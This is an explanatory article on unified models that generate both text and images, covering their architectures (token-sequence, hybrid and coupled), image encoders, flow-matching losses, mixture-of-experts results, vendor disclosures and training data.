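# Unified models that write both text and images: how they are built, how scale affects them, and how to test their safety

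## What a unified text-and-image model is

A unified text-and-image model is one generative model that takes in text and images and can produce both. It can answer a question about a photograph, or make a new picture from a sentence, with or without a photograph. Researchers usually call producing text from an image *understanding*, and producing an image from text, other images, or both *generation*. Until recently, different systems did these two jobs. Vision-language models take in images but answer only in words, while image generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 turn a written description into a picture but cannot discuss it afterwards. Combining the two jobs raises questions that neither system raised alone, such as whether a model can use facts it learned from text when it makes pictures, and whether a model that refuses to write something also refuses to draw it.

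### The working parts

At the centre of nearly all these models sits a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. Attention layers let tokens exchange information, and feed-forward layers then process each token on its own. Language models learn by next-token prediction. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model assigns the probability

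$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and training adjusts the network so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This is autoregressive generation.

An image encoder typically divides a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, divided into 16-pixel squares, gives 256 patches. A transformer can take in these vectors directly, in which case they are called continuous image tokens. Alternatively, a component called a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, and keeps only the number of that entry. This rounding loses some detail. The number is a discrete image token, and a transformer can predict it the same way it predicts a word. An image decoder turns tokens back into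 pixels. Some models use both kinds of token. *Argus-Unified* (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that takes in pictures as continuous tokens and generates them as discrete ones.

Diffusion is the other common way to make a picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, so that the whole image sharpens at once instead of growing token by token. Flow matching is a form of diffusion with a fairly simple recipe. Take a real image $x$ and some noise $\varepsilon$, and mix them in proportion $t$:

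$$x_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,x$$

The line from the noise $\varepsilon$ to the image $x$ points in the direction $x-\varepsilon$. The network takes the mixture of the two, $t$ and the user's request as input, and learns to predict that direction. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise at $t=0$ and takes small steps in the directions it predicts until $t=1$. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then converts to pixels.

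Training usually has two phases. Pretraining, the longer phase, uses a large, general body of data. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, chosen set to teach the model to follow instructions or decline some of them. Builders often skip part of pretraining by starting from someone else's model. Zhuang and colleagues started with a vision-language model that could already read images and left its encoder unchanged. They trained a quantizer and a decoder on top of the encoder before training the language model to both read and generate images.

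### One request, two arrangements

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a cat and types: draw the animal in this photo wearing a hat, and explain your choice.

In the older arrangement, a chatbot handles the conversation and sends image requests to a separate generator. ChatGPT worked this way from late 2023. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), DALL·E 3 took a text prompt as input, and the company added it to ChatGPT as an "image generation component". Suppose a user uploads a photo of their cat and asks for a picture of it in a hat, with an explanation of the choice. The chatbot reads the photo and writes a prompt, perhaps "a grey tabby with white paws on a windowsill, wearing a tweed detective's hat". The generator receives only that prompt, so it draws a grey tabby but not the user's cat, filling in any markings the prompt left out from its own training. The chatbot then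 explains the choice of hat. Unless the system feeds the finished picture back to it, the chatbot hasn't processed that picture, and its explanation will still describe a tweed hat even if the generator drew a bowler.

In a unified model, the photo becomes image tokens in the same sequence as the typed request. The network attends to those tokens while it produces the new image, so the cat's real markings are available throughout. It then writes its explanation with the photo, the request and the new picture all in the sequence, so it can describe the hat it actually drew. The explanation may not report how the model really came to choose that hat, since the model produces it the way it produces any other text. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement for image generation in GPT-4o, shows almost exactly this request. A user supplies a cat photo, asks for a detective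 hat and a monocle, and over several more turns makes the same cat the hero of a video game.

According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the most important effect of the switch away from DALL·E is control, because the developer can align the images with the rest of the behaviour and character training it gives the model.

### Three families, and an argument about one of them

*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers models from three designs, and most models in the field fit one of the three.

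Token-sequence models predict both text and images one token at a time. Given the cat request, such a model outputs a marker that opens an image, then hundreds of codebook numbers, then a closing marker, then the words of the explanation. A decoder turns the numbers into pixels. Niu and colleagues use Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as their example.

Single-transformer hybrids use the same network to write text token by token and to draw images by diffusion. To draw the cat, the transformer starts with a block of noise and removes the noise over repeated passes, attending to the photo and the request each time, until the block is clean. Then it returns to predicting words. ByteDance's BAGEL is one example.

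Coupled models join a language model to a separate diffusion model that has its own weights (the numbers a network learns in training). The older chatbot arrangement was similar, but the chatbot passed on a sentence, which a person or a filter could read, while a coupled model passes on vectors. In Alibaba's Qwen-Image, the diffusion model works from the language model's last hidden state, meaning the vectors that come out of its final layer. Salesforce's BLIP3-o instead adds extra inputs, called learned queries, to collect the information. Vectors can carry details that nobody would have put into words, though whether they do depends on the training.

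A few models fit none of these. Zhuang and colleagues mention some, including MMaDA, that use diffusion for both text and images, and they consider this approach still at an early stage.

Researchers disagree about whether coupled models count as unified. Zhuang and colleagues think a diffusion model placed on top of a finished vision-language model is not fully unified, because the two are "loosely coupled" and have separate token spaces. Niu and colleagues include Qwen-Image among their unified models under the label "shallow fusion". Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, put Qwen-Image in their generation-only group, next to the ordinary image generator FLUX.1-dev. It seems more likely that they did this because Alibaba published Qwen-Image as an image generator, with a vision-language model inside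 it to read the prompt, than because they exclude models with separate generators. Their list of unified models includes OmniGen2, which they describe as a language model combined with a diffusion backbone.

Calling a model "unified" tells a builder or tester less than knowing whether the same weights produce the text and the images and, if not, what passes between the two sets of weights. In a coupled model, someone could fine-tune the language half to refuse a request without changing any weights in the half that generates images. The broad usage, which counts any model that can take in and produce both text and images as unified, is fine as long as the writer mentions the separate generator.

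### From CM3 to the current models

The token-sequence approach came first. In January 2022, researchers at Meta published CM3, a transformer trained on web pages with discrete image tokens placed among the text, so it could fill in either. Meta's Chameleon followed in May 2024, with versions of 7 and 34 billion parameters trained on mixed sequences from the start. In August 2024, Transfusion, also led by researchers at Meta, showed that one transformer could learn both next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images, which is the design the hybrids follow.

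Commercial products developed separately. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, and that August its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described a model that generates "any combination of text, audio, and image outputs". ChatGPT kept using DALL·E for images until 25 March 2025, when OpenAI turned on GPT-4o's own image generation. Google had released a similar function for Gemini slightly earlier, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*. In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, and in November Fortin and Raisinghani introduced a successor built on Gemini 3 Pro in *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and version 2.5 in September. By November 2026 Google was moving its design app to Nano Banana 2.1, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana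 2.1 for sharper text*.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download and study, multiplied over the same period. DeepSeek released Janus-Pro in January 2025, ByteDance and Salesforce released BAGEL and BLIP3-o that May, and Qwen-Image came out in August. Building a unified model has also become much cheaper. In 2026, Zhuang and colleagues at Sony AI trained their half-billion-parameter model on public data for about $2,000.

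### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's clearest statement about GPT-4o's architecture is its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025), which places image generation "deep in the architecture" of the model. It describes the new system as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", in contrast to DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. In 2024, OpenAI had written that one neural network processes all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs. Together, these statements suggest a token-sequence model or something close to it. The statements don't specify what kind of image tokens the model uses, how many it uses per picture, or what converts them into pixels.

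Another clue is a sample picture in the launch post, a photo of a whiteboard whose writing is spelled out in the prompt. The writing lists some drawbacks of modelling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer", and the fix it gives is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". A diagram in the corner reads "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". If that describes GPT-4o, the transformer predicts the image tokens and a diffusion model then renders them, which would put the product somewhere between the token-sequence and coupled designs. But OpenAI asked a model to draw this text to show off its handwriting, so it is suggestive evidence rather than a specification.

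OpenAI's March 2025 description covers the first version, and the company has not extended it to the successors. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" or "GPT for images" and would not specify whether it was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid. In OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that release, requests go to an "image generation model", elsewhere an "image generation tool", and a thinking mode adds a reasoning stack that develops the user's prompt first. This wording fits either a separate generator that a chatbot calls or a unified model behind an ordinary software interface. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) adds a general paragraph on training data but also leaves out the architecture. It reports that OpenAI's testers measured the model's knowledge of biology and hacking by having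 it draw a picture containing its reasoning and answer, then grading the answer in the picture. This roundabout method hints that the deployed model could not simply reply in text, though the testers may have wanted to examine image output in particular.

Google's model cards for two Gemini image models, and the cards they refer to, do not explain how the models generate images. Under "Architecture", Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers the reader to that model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only some of the network's blocks. It lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, but only text as output. For the newer and faster model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) refers the reader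 to Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers the reader to Gemini 3 Pro.

Google describes the output of Gemini 3 Pro Image inconsistently. The model card lists images, while the developer page, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image*, lists images and text. The phrase "based on" also fits all three families, since Google could have trained Gemini further to emit image tokens, trained it to denoise, or attached a diffusion model to it.

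This matters to anyone who tests these products to learn about unified models. Suppose a product describes a landmark correctly but draws it wrong. One network may have the knowledge but fail to use it when drawing, two separate networks may not share the knowledge, or a chatbot may have written an image prompt that left it out. The tester can't distinguish these cases from the outside, and only the first is a finding about a model that does both jobs with the same weights.

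This problem appears in published work. Wang and colleagues list GPT-Image-1, the name under which OpenAI sells GPT-4o's image generation to developers, as a closed unified model, and score it on both understanding and generation. But in their illustrated examples, the "GPT Family" uses GPT-5-mini for text and GPT-Image-1 for images. If the scores come from the same pairing, the measured gap between understanding and generation is between two separate products.

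Refusals are even harder to interpret. In Images 2.0, OpenAI's classifiers block some requests before they reach the image model, and a separate monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A tester who counts refusals is therefore measuring the whole system, not just the model. That may be the right measure for a customer or a regulator, since the whole system is what people use. Claims about unified models in general have to rely on open models such as BAGEL and Janus-Pro, because researchers can examine what their weights do and retrain them. But the versions they tested have around 7 billion parameters, and results at that size may not hold for the models inside ChatGPT or Gemini.

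## Designing the model: image tokens, output method and shared layers

The designers of a unified model must decide how to turn images into tokens, how the model generates images, and which layers text and images share. Published models tend to differ in all three, as well as in size and data, so it is hard to judge any single choice by comparing their scores. Controlled experiments make this easier. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained a long series of models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), also from Meta, used a similar set-up five months later. Both papers used small models, most with about 1.5 billion parameters active per token, and images that were mostly 224 pixels wide.

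### Turning an image into tokens

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Cutting it into 14-pixel squares gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 tokens. In the simplest design, each token is the 588 raw colour values of its square, which the transformer receives after a light projection. This keeps all the information in the picture, but the transformer must also learn what fur or a hat looks like.

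A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network trained to compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and then restore it. Many diffusion image generators work on such a grid. A typical VAE shrinks each side eightfold, so a 256 by 256 picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid with 1,024 positions. The VAE of Stable Diffusion 3 keeps 16 numbers at each position, for a total of 16,384, compared with 196,608 in the original picture. The restored picture looks close to the original. But because the VAE is trained mainly to restore pictures accurately, its latents record what each patch looks like and are not organized by what the picture shows. For example, two photos of the same cat from different angles can have very different latents.

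A semantic encoder has roughly the opposite strengths. SigLIP 2 learned from pictures paired with text, so its features describe content. At each of its layers, Tong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photo and measured how well a decoder could rebuild the pixels. From the first layer to the last, the classifier's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the rebuilt picture's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. That drop means about seven times the squared error per pixel. The team's models use the last layer's features. For the user who wants their own cat in a hat, these features should preserve the grey tabby with white paws but may well lose the exact pattern of its stripes.

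Discrete codes lose further information because the quantizer rounds the encoder's output. *Manzano* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a unified model from Apple whose encoder can reduce an image to a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, each of which is rounded to one of about 64,000 codes. Each code takes 16 bits, so the 196 codes for an image take up less than 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

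Li and colleagues also tested how rounding affects image understanding. They kept the encoder's weights fixed and gave a one-billion-parameter language model either rounded or unrounded features. On charts, documents and other text-heavy pictures, the average score was 73.3 with unrounded features and 62.3 with rounded ones. On general questions about pictures, the gap was under two points. The larger drop on text-heavy pictures makes sense, because an answer there can depend on a small digit in a table. Manzano therefore uses continuous tokens for reading images and discrete tokens for writing them, produced by two small adapters on the same encoder.

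Tong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of encoders. They merged each two-by-two block of VAE positions into one longer vector so that every encoder gave the transformer 256 tokens per picture. As expected, SigLIP 2 beat the VAEs from Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 at answering questions about pictures. On two benchmarks that check whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies, it also beat them at generation, which many designers had assumed needs a VAE. Raw pixels produced worse pictures than semantic features, but the gap was smaller on question answering. Raw pixels also gave the lowest text perplexity, though every encoder came close to a text-only model on that measure.

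One plausible reason for the generation result is that a transformer can connect the word "tabby" to an image more easily if the image features already group tabbies together. The benchmarks also favour an encoder whose main weakness is fine detail. GenEval and DPG-Bench score a picture on whether it has the right objects with the right attributes in the right places, and hardly penalise errors in details such as a tabby's stripes.

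### Writing the image

One method is to generate the image token by token. Manzano's language model has a joint vocabulary of text and image tokens and is trained entirely by next-token prediction. A separate diffusion decoder, with 0.9 to 3.5 billion parameters, then draws the picture from the image tokens. The language model determines what is in the picture, and the decoder adds the detail. Li and colleagues' tests are consistent with this division. A larger decoder raised human ratings of structural integrity by 9.9 points, left instruction following unchanged, and slightly reduced aesthetic quality.

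The argument for this method is mostly that builders can reuse the mature software and training methods of large language models. Li and colleagues scaled their language model to 30 billion parameters. They did not run a controlled test against flow matching inside the transformer, so their results don't show which method produces better images. A known drawback of generating an image token by token is that the model can't revise earlier tokens. Once it has chosen a token for the top-left corner, every later token has to fit it.

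Tong and colleagues use the other method, flow matching inside the same transformer that writes the text, following Meta's Transfusion. Their training combines two losses. The one for text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

This is ordinary next-token prediction, where $x_{<i}$ is everything before the $i$-th text token and $\theta$ is the set of network weights. Because of the minus sign, better predictions give a smaller loss.

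For images, the model learns flow matching on the clean image tokens $z$. The training program draws a fresh $t$ between 0 and 1 for each image and mixes the tokens with noise $\varepsilon$ to get $z_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,z$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,z,\varepsilon}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(z-\varepsilon)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted direction and $c$ is the context (the text and images earlier in the sequence). The double bars measure the distance between that prediction and the true direction $z-\varepsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images, noise and values of $t$. In the total, text has a weight of 1 and images a weight of 3:

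$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

The text and image losses measure different things in different units, so the weights of 1 and 3 do not mean that images count three times as much as text. Builders choose the weights by trial. Transfusion used 1 and 6, and *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a model from the Chinese company SenseTime that works on raw pixels, uses 0.1 and 1.

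Fixed weights are a disadvantage when the designer is still choosing an encoder, because image losses differ greatly in size between encoders. Tong and colleagues tried setting the weights automatically. They kept a running average $c_{\text{target}}$ of the two losses and gave each loss the weight $c_{\text{target}}/\mathcal{L}$, which scales the larger one down and the smaller one up. With SigLIP 2, the score on DPG-Bench, which tests how well images match long, detailed prompts, rose from 0.570 to 0.612, while text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36. The direction of these changes is unsurprising, given the losses in some of their other runs. Text loss there was about 2.7 and image loss about 0.48, and with those values the method would weight images five to six times as heavily as text, instead of three times.

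Tong and colleagues also include a setting, $\alpha$, meant to shift the emphasis between text and images by changing how much each loss contributes to the running average. In the formulas as printed, however, $\alpha$ changes only the overall size of the loss, because both weights have the same numerator, $c_{\text{target}}$, which cancels out of their ratio. To control the balance, a builder would need an extra factor on one of the weights.

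The transformer also needs an attention mask, a rule for which tokens can attend to which. Suppose a sequence contains a request, then a picture, then an explanation. Each word in the request attends only to the words before it, because otherwise the model could see the token it is supposed to predict. The picture's 256 tokens attend to the whole request and to one another in both directions, since a picture has no natural first or last patch. Words in the explanation attend to everything before them, including the picture. In Tong and colleagues' training, those later words attend to a version of the picture with noise mixed in. SenseNova-U1 instead separates clean tokens from noisy ones. Noisy tokens can attend to the clean text and images before them, but clean tokens never attend to noisy ones. This prevents the noise used in generating images from affecting how the model reads clean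 text and images, but it makes the sequence more complicated.

When the trained model produces the marker that opens an image, the program pauses the text and appends 256 vectors of pure noise. It then moves all 256 towards an image in 25 small steps of size $\Delta t$:

$$z_{t+\Delta t}=z_t+\Delta t\;v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a path when you know only the direction at each point. Tong and colleagues also use classifier-free guidance to make images follow the prompt more closely. During training, they hide the context 10% of the time so that the network learns to generate images with and without a prompt. During generation, they make both predictions at each step and amplify the difference between them.

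A smaller decision concerns what the network outputs. It can predict the direction $z-\varepsilon$, or it can predict the clean image tokens, $\hat z$, and let the program work out the direction. From the definition of $z_t$ it follows that $z-z_t=(1-t)(z-\varepsilon)$, so the direction is

$$v=\frac{\hat z-z_t}{1-t}$$

The two targets are equivalent in theory, but they place different demands on the network. Noise varies freely in every dimension, whereas real images occupy a small part of the space of possible values. A network that predicts the clean image can ignore the rest of that space, which should matter more when the token vectors are long, as SigLIP 2's are. In the mixture-of-experts models that Tong and colleagues tested, predicting the clean features gave better pictures with SigLIP 2 at every setting. With FLUX.1's VAE, predicting the direction worked better, and predicting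 the clean latents made text perplexity jump as the experts got smaller. A designer who changes the encoder should therefore test the prediction target again.

### What text and images share

In the simplest design, text and images pass through the same layers. Tong and colleagues started from such a model, using latents from Stable Diffusion's VAE, and added one change at a time while keeping the data, number of tokens and computation equal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

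| Design | Text perplexity (lower is better) | DPG-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers shared, VAE latents | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward layers for text and images | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 features instead of VAE latents | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts instead of two fixed sets of feed-forward layers | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Switching the prediction target from the direction to the clean features then raised the DPG-Bench score to 0.65.

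Separate feed-forward layers improve the model without adding computation, because each token still goes through only one set. They do increase the total size from 1.5 to 2.3 billion parameters. Switching the encoder to SigLIP 2 improved images a lot but made almost no difference to text. FLUX.1's VAE had a slightly better perplexity than SigLIP 2, 14.96 against 15.06, and scored 0.498 on DPG-Bench.

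The mixture of experts (MoE) brought the largest gain in text. A learned router sends each token to 16 small feed-forward blocks from a pool, typically of 256. The comparison matches computation but not memory. Tong and colleagues' MoE models with 256 experts hold about 13.5 billion parameters, against 2.3 billion for the design with two fixed sets, so some of the gain must come from the extra capacity. The MoE is therefore less attractive when memory is scarce. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* provides a stricter test on two trillion tokens, comparing a 13.5-billion-parameter MoE with an ordinary 3.5-billion-parameter model that uses more than twice as much computation per token. The MoE still did slightly better, with a perplexity of 11.97 against 12.14 and a DPG-Bench score of 0.676 against 0.667.

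Tong and colleagues found that, with computation fixed, many small experts worked better than a few large ones. As the experts got narrower, image quality stopped improving at a width of 2,048, while text kept improving down to 512. Increasing the number of experts at a width of 512, up to 1,008, continued to help text with either encoder, SigLIP 2 or FLUX.1's VAE. It also continued to help images with SigLIP 2, but the image loss levelled off with the VAE. Giving text and images one permanently active expert each only lowered perplexity from 14.80 to 14.79.

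With no preset division of experts, the router assigned far more of them to text than to images. Early layers used mostly text experts, while later layers had more image experts and more that handled both. Tong and colleagues also compared which experts the image tokens used during captioning and image generation. Usage correlated at 0.90 or higher in every layer, which they take as a sign that the model learned one visual representation for both tasks. This is suggestive, but the correlation probably overstates the similarity. Text experts have usage rates near zero in both tasks, which alone raises the correlation. Two tasks can also use the same expert in different ways.

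Tong and colleagues then tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of science, culture and other subjects. Models with semantic encoders scored three to four times as high as VAE-based ones in every category, however the weights were divided. Among the models that used SigLIP 2, the MoE did best. The choice of image token therefore seems to affect how well a model uses facts when generating images, at least at this size.

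*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* examines in more detail which layers text and images should share. It compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens with models trained on only one of the two. When text and images shared all layers, text perplexity was 0.272 worse than in the text-only model, and image loss was also worse than in the image-only model. With separate feed-forward layers, the model beat both single-type models, by 0.211 on text perplexity and 0.0168 on image loss. Separating the attention layers as well cut those gains to 0.045 and 0.0064. Separating the final normalisation layer, which adjusts the scale of the vectors, also reduced the gains. With all three separate, the model performed almost exactly like two unconnected models.

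The paper concludes that shared attention and normalisation let text and images help each other, while separate feed-forward layers stop them competing for capacity. The conclusion about feed-forward layers is solid, since Tong and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary data. The conclusion about attention is weaker for two reasons. First, the experiment used deliberately simple data to make the differences easier to see, pairing text with single-colour backgrounds and images with words like "aaaa". Second, the version with separate attention weights also had no attention between text and images, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of separate weights. It therefore doesn't test the design of SenseNova-U1, which gives text and images separate attention weights but still lets their tokens attend to one another.

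The choice of simple data mattered, because the same paper shows that the benefit depends on how hard the other task is. It kept the text as ordinary web pages and made the images gradually more complex. Compared with training on text alone, text perplexity improved by 0.211 with plain backgrounds and by 0.183 with random noise, but worsened by 0.052 with video and by 0.075 with natural photographs. Every kind of text helped image generation, and the simplest text helped most. The paper proposes that training on two tasks always brings some benefit, but that complex data uses up enough of the network's capacity to outweigh it.

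Surprisingly, training on blank coloured squares makes a model better at predicting web pages. To check whether merely processing extra tokens changes the result, the researchers included the second kind of data with its loss weight set to zero. That run matched the single-task baseline, so the gain seems to come from learning the second task, though it remains unclear what the model learns from blank squares that helps with text. Photographs worsen perplexity by well under one percent, but every run used the same random seed, so we don't know how much that figure would vary between repeats. For a designer, this means real images do very little harm to text prediction once the feed-forward layers are separate. Which data to mix and when to introduce it also matter, but those choices are part of the training plan.

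### Two encoders, or none

The results so far favour one semantic encoder for both reading and drawing, but well-known models such as DeepSeek's Janus models and ByteDance's BAGEL use a semantic encoder for reading and a separate one that preserves pixels for drawing. The reason for separating them is that reading a picture requires its meaning while drawing it requires its details, and across SigLIP 2's layers, features that are good for one task are poor for the other. Using two encoders also lets the builder choose the best existing component for each task.

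The reconstruction scores in *SenseNova-U1* show how large the problem can be. On 256-pixel images, FLUX.1's VAE reaches a PSNR of 30.43. A decoder that uses unmodified features from DINOv2, a semantic encoder trained without captions, reaches 18.36, or about 16 times the squared error. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that semantic encoders can still lag behind VAEs in reconstructing fine detail, but point out that training the decoder on more and better-chosen data can reduce the gap. Two systems, UniFlow and UAE, close the gap by modifying a DINOv2 encoder to retain more detail, and score 30.66 and 32.74. Designers can therefore correct this weakness in off-the-shelf semantic encoders through training, though the scores don't measure how much understanding the modified encoders keep.

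Tong and colleagues directly tested a model with two encoders, using SigLIP 2 to read images and Stable Diffusion's VAE to draw them. It did worse than SigLIP 2 alone on both perplexity and DPG-Bench. This was the weakest of their VAEs, and a better one would probably have helped a little. When each VAE was used alone, though, FLUX.1's scored only about 0.03 more than Stable Diffusion's, while SigLIP 2 scored 0.10 more. Li and colleagues also got worse results with two encoders. Their two-encoder version scored 65 on GenEval and 17 on WISE, while Manzano's shared encoder scored 77 and 35. They suspect that the language model struggles with two unrelated kinds of image token. But their two-encoder version drew pictures only 128 pixels wide, because larger ones needed more tokens and followed instructions less well. It also generated discrete codes, whereas BAGEL uses flow matching.

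Results from finished models make the case against two encoders seem weaker. In the WISE scores that Li and colleagues collected, BAGEL scores 0.52, the 30-billion-parameter Manzano 0.54, and FLUX.1-dev, an ordinary image generator that uses a VAE, 0.50. These systems differ in size and data, so we can't tell from the scores which encoder is better. But if VAE latents really kept knowledge from reaching the picture, we would expect to see some of the threefold gap found in the small models, and we don't. More training may compensate for using the wrong kind of token.

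*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* offers another argument for two encoders. In a test with computer-generated scenes, models that had been shown a colour or shape only in reading tasks could not draw it, and the knowledge did not transfer in the other direction either. Treating this as support for separate representations seems a stretch, because the models in the paper's main experiments already used the same SigLIP 2 features for both tasks. The result shows that a shared encoder is not enough for transfer, but it doesn't show that two would be better. The paper's own comparison of four kinds of image token is mild evidence against two encoders. Plain backgrounds improved text perplexity by 0.211 with SigLIP 2 and by 0.266 with raw pixels, but by only 0.024 with two encoders. The benefit to image generation was about the same for two encoders as for raw pixels.

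The other alternative is to drop the encoder altogether. SenseTime's March 2026 announcement, *NEO-unify*, presented a model with neither a semantic encoder nor a VAE, and SenseNova-U1 scaled up the design that May. Two small convolution layers turn each 32-by-32-pixel square into one token. Each square contains 3,072 colour values, which can all fit in the token vector's 4,096 entries. The large squares also keep sequences short. A 2,048-by-2,048-pixel picture becomes 4,096 tokens, a quarter as many as an eightfold VAE with two-by-two merging would produce.

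SenseNova-U1 writes images by flow matching directly on pixels and predicts the clean picture, as Tong and colleagues' best model predicts clean features. It has to adjust the noise to the size of the picture. In a large picture, neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, so a network can average over them and see through noise that would hide a small picture. The model therefore multiplies the noise by

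$$\sigma_R=\sqrt{\frac{N}{64}}$$

where $N$ is the number of image tokens. A 256-pixel square has 64 tokens and gets ordinary noise, while a 2,048-pixel square gets noise eight times as strong.

SenseNova-U1 uses a mixture of transformers, in which text and images have separate attention weights, normalisation and feed-forward layers, and interact only through attention between their tokens. Tong and colleagues also tested this design, and it performed worse than the MoE. But they trained from scratch, and they note that a mixture of transformers has worked well for people who start from an existing language model. SenseTime did start from an existing model, one that could already read images, and froze that half while training the drawing half. A larger version of SenseNova-U1 combines the two designs, with 128 experts for reading and 32 for drawing.

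The evidence that such a model retains detail comes from a reconstruction test of a 2-billion-parameter NEO-unify, in which the drawing half had to reproduce pictures using only the output of the frozen reading half. It reached a PSNR of 31.56. The paper reports the same score for FLUX.1's VAE at that resolution, although SenseTime's original announcement put the VAE at 32.65. NEO-unify scored lower than the VAE on SSIM, a measure of how well local structure matches, with 0.85 against 0.93 (1 is perfect). This is a good result for a model with no VAE and much larger patches, and it suggests that features for reading can also preserve pixel detail. The weaker pictures that Tong and colleagues got from raw pixels may therefore be partly due to limited computation and scale. They thought that more of both might help, and SenseNova-U1 was trained on about 3.4 trillion tokens, starting from a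 model that could already read.

Raw pixels instead cause problems at the output. SenseNova-U1's final layer turns each token into a 32 by 32 pixel square independently, so the pictures can show a faint grid where the squares meet. To limit this, the developers froze the last few layers of the drawing half during later training. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), released in September, replaces the final layer with a decoder that arranges the tokens in a grid and enlarges it by factors of 2, 2 and 8. Between these steps, small convolutions combine information from neighbouring areas. Training also adds a perceptual loss, which compares the features that another network extracts from the generated and real pictures, so that training penalises wrong textures as well as wrong pixel values. According to the developers, the new version has far fewer visible seams and can draw pictures up to 4,096 pixels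 square. However, joining patches together is part of what a VAE decoder does, so the new decoder brings back a little of what the developers had set out to remove.

A designer who mainly wants good editing probably has more to gain from better editing data than from switching to raw pixels. Raw pixels should help, because the model has to leave most of the picture exactly as it was. Manzano uses compact codes and can't do this through the language model alone, so Li and colleagues also give the original picture to the diffusion decoder. But on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark, the two versions of SenseNova-U1, which works with raw pixels, score 3.90 and 3.91 out of 5. That is well above BAGEL (3.20) but well below Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a dedicated editor (4.51). SenseNova-U1's developers attribute the shortfall to their editing data. They also write that the model outperforms existing open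 unified systems at editing, but in their own table Ovis-U1, a much smaller unified model, scores 3.97 and Emu3.5 scores 4.41. Emu3.5 works with discrete codes, which should lose the most detail, though its size (32 billion parameters) may explain part of its lead.

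## Assembling the training data and deciding its order

SenseNova-U1's developers blamed its weak editing on their data, and for the next version they assembled about 38 million editing examples. For every skill in a unified model, developers have to decide which examples to train on, how many to use, and when in training to introduce them.

### What each kind of data teaches

Plain text, mostly from web pages, teaches the model language and most of its facts. Image-caption pairs teach it how words relate to pictures. The same pair can train the model to describe the picture, if the picture comes first in the sequence, or to generate the picture, if the caption comes first. Tong and colleagues found such pairs essential for both skills.

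A model can learn what pictures look like from images without captions. Over 90% of the generation samples used to train the open text-to-image model LLaDA-Image had no captions, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *全扩散架构、无需图文对预训练，LLaDA杀穿开源文生图* (2026). Its developers kept the captioned pairs for a later stage, which trained the model to follow prompts.

Video adds motion and change to the training data. Tong and colleagues fed it to their models as separate frames, one per second, and tested its value on a navigation task. The model sees four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command, then predicts the next view. The team started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data and compared the effects of adding 50 billion tokens of different kinds of data. Plain video helped most, and it helped more than adding the same amount of extra navigation data.

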